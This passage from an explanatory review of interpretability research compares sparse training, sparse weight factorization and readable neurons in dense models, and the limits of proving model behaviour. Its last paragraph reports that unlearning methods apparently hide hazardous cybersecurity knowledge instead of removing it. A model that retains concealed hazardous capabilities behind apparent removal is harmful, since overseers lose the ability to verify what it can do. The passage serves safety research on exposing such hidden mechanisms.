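They also used cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a model's layers in a more readable form, to trace how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is". Five attention heads carry 80 percent of the influence from "large" to the answer "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Because closed links contribute exactly zero, computing each diagram of these influences took minutes instead of hours.

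These circuit sizes come from a kind of test that Drori found can be misleading. Draye and colleagues also tried replacing the deleted parts with zeros and with average values, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. They warn that sparse circuits are not complete explanations of a model's behaviour.

Which gates are closed depends on the input, as with inactive neurons, so closed gates help a proof less than zero weights do. A token behind a closed gate can also still weaken the link to another token, because attention divides each token's score by a total over all tokens and Draye and colleagues apply the gates after this division. The feed-forward layers keep all their dense weights.

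The method does have one large practical advantage over training a weight-sparse model from scratch. It has already worked on a model with 7 billion parameters, with almost no loss of ability. A developer could deploy the resulting model, so any later proof would be about the model in use.

### Splitting dense weights into sparse factors

Yan and colleagues make the weights of a trained model sparse, in a roundabout way. In August 2026 they proposed replacing a dense matrix *W* with a product of two sparse ones, *A* and *B*. Between *A* and *B* is a row of new units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can rank and delete these units like neurons. The method looks for the factors that minimize

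$$\mathbb{E}_h \,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

where *h* is an activation that the model produces on a small sample of text.

Replacing a single matrix worked on models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B. The replacements predicted text as well as those from methods that train an auxiliary network, used less than 1 percent of the data, and produced circuits with fewer edges. When Yan and colleagues tried dense factors that reproduce *W* exactly, the circuits needed more edges, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

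For GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers with sparse factorized versions. The small errors from these replacements added up to give a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the values of the nonzero entries, while keeping their positions fixed, lowered the loss to 3.44. A model of the same size that they trained from scratch to be weight-sparse reached 3.45. Both models have 26.8 million nonzero weights, about a third of the original number. Making the factorized model took 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar quality. On the other two, deleting the circuit from the model trained from scratch did little harm or even improved performance, so the circuit search had missed the mechanism.

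Converting a dense model into a sparse one therefore seems to take much less compute than training a sparse one, at least when the converted model keeps a third of its weights. Yan and colleagues don't report a full replacement anywhere near as sparse as one that keeps one weight in a thousand.

The factors also help a proof less than their sparsity suggests. A product of sparse matrices can be dense, so if *AB* is close to *W*, it has nearly the same small entries as *W*. Otherwise, the remainder *W* − *AB* is large. In one GPT-2 layer, factors with a quarter as many nonzero entries as *W* left a remainder whose overall size (Frobenius norm) was 42 percent of *W*'s. The language model still predicted well because the method puts the error into directions that activations seldom take, but a worst-case proof about the original model could not assume that activations never take them.

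Yan and colleagues acknowledge that matching the dense model's average loss does not guarantee agreement with it on every input. The factors are also not unique, so a different text sample or starting point could give different units and a different circuit for the same behaviour. They advise against treating their method as proof that a model is understood or safe.

### Readable neurons in dense models

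Several studies from 2026 challenge the belief behind much of the argument for sparse training, that the neurons of dense models are too tangled to interpret.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, choose between singular and plural verbs. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should continue with "does", not "do". About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results. The model kept its preference for the right verb when the researchers set all other neurons to their average values, and lost it when they set only these 200 to theirs. The model has about 460,000 neurons, and the 200 can include the same neuron more than once because the researchers counted it separately at each position in the text.

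Earlier studies had found much larger circuits, and Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices. First, the earlier studies usually looked at the output of a whole feed-forward layer, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance more accurately, by treating the nonlinear parts of the model as linear around the input in question. With both changes, circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, without the need to train an autoencoder.

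Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital for most of 50 such questions. However, they say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily.

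In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons in normally trained networks are already interpretable. He traces much of the belief in tangled neurons to InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no readable neurons, and blames flaws in its architecture and weak tools for studying it, not superposition. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. In language models, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis.

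In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. These subjects seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

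*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, presents neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one test on a mixture-of-experts model, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token to stay within that 2.9 percent. The required share falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number they need rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. An explanation of a single prediction would therefore get longer with scale even if every neuron were perfectly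 readable.

### What readable neurons leave unproved

If these findings hold up, they weaken one argument for weight-sparse training. It is hard to justify 100 to 1,000 times as much compute just to get neurons with clear meanings if ordinary models already have them. Cammarata's account of InceptionV1 suggests that changes to the architecture that take less compute may be enough. Starting from a trained dense model, as Draye and colleagues do, would also make more sense than training a separate sparse one.

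The argument from the number of connections is less affected. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights: two for each of the 4,096 channels it reads and one for each of the 4,096 it writes to. The two neurons and two attention channels in the sparse model's string circuit have 41 edges between them. A good description of the Llama neuron covers what it responds to and what it adds, but a worst-case proof also needs a limit on the combined effect of all 12,288 weights. For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to preserve 80 percent of the model's preference. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found far fewer describable weights in dense models than in sparse ones, but their dense models were small, so the comparison with Llama is only suggestive.

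The difference between understanding a model and proving something about it is clearest in the weakly active neurons that Tigges and colleagues set to zero, 3,776 in each layer. If each of these neurons shifts some output score by an amount *e*, together they typically shift it by about 61*e*, but by 3,776*e* in the worst case. The loss rose by 2.9 percent without them, which shows that their shifts seldom add up to anything near the worst case on ordinary text. A proof would have to rule out such a sum for every input in the class.

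Descriptions of neurons are also based on sampled text, and an exception that is rare for one neuron may not be rare in a circuit. If 1 percent of each neuron's contributions mix two unrelated concepts, a circuit of 200 neurons would contain about two such mixtures on a typical input. Researchers also cannot tell from sampled text what a neuron does on an input unlike any in the sample. As testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, one reason to study mechanisms is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has yet observed.

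In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Reading individual neurons helped to expose this, which is a good reason to study them. But finding one hidden mechanism doesn't show that there are no others, and ruling those out would still require a bound on everything the descriptions leave out.
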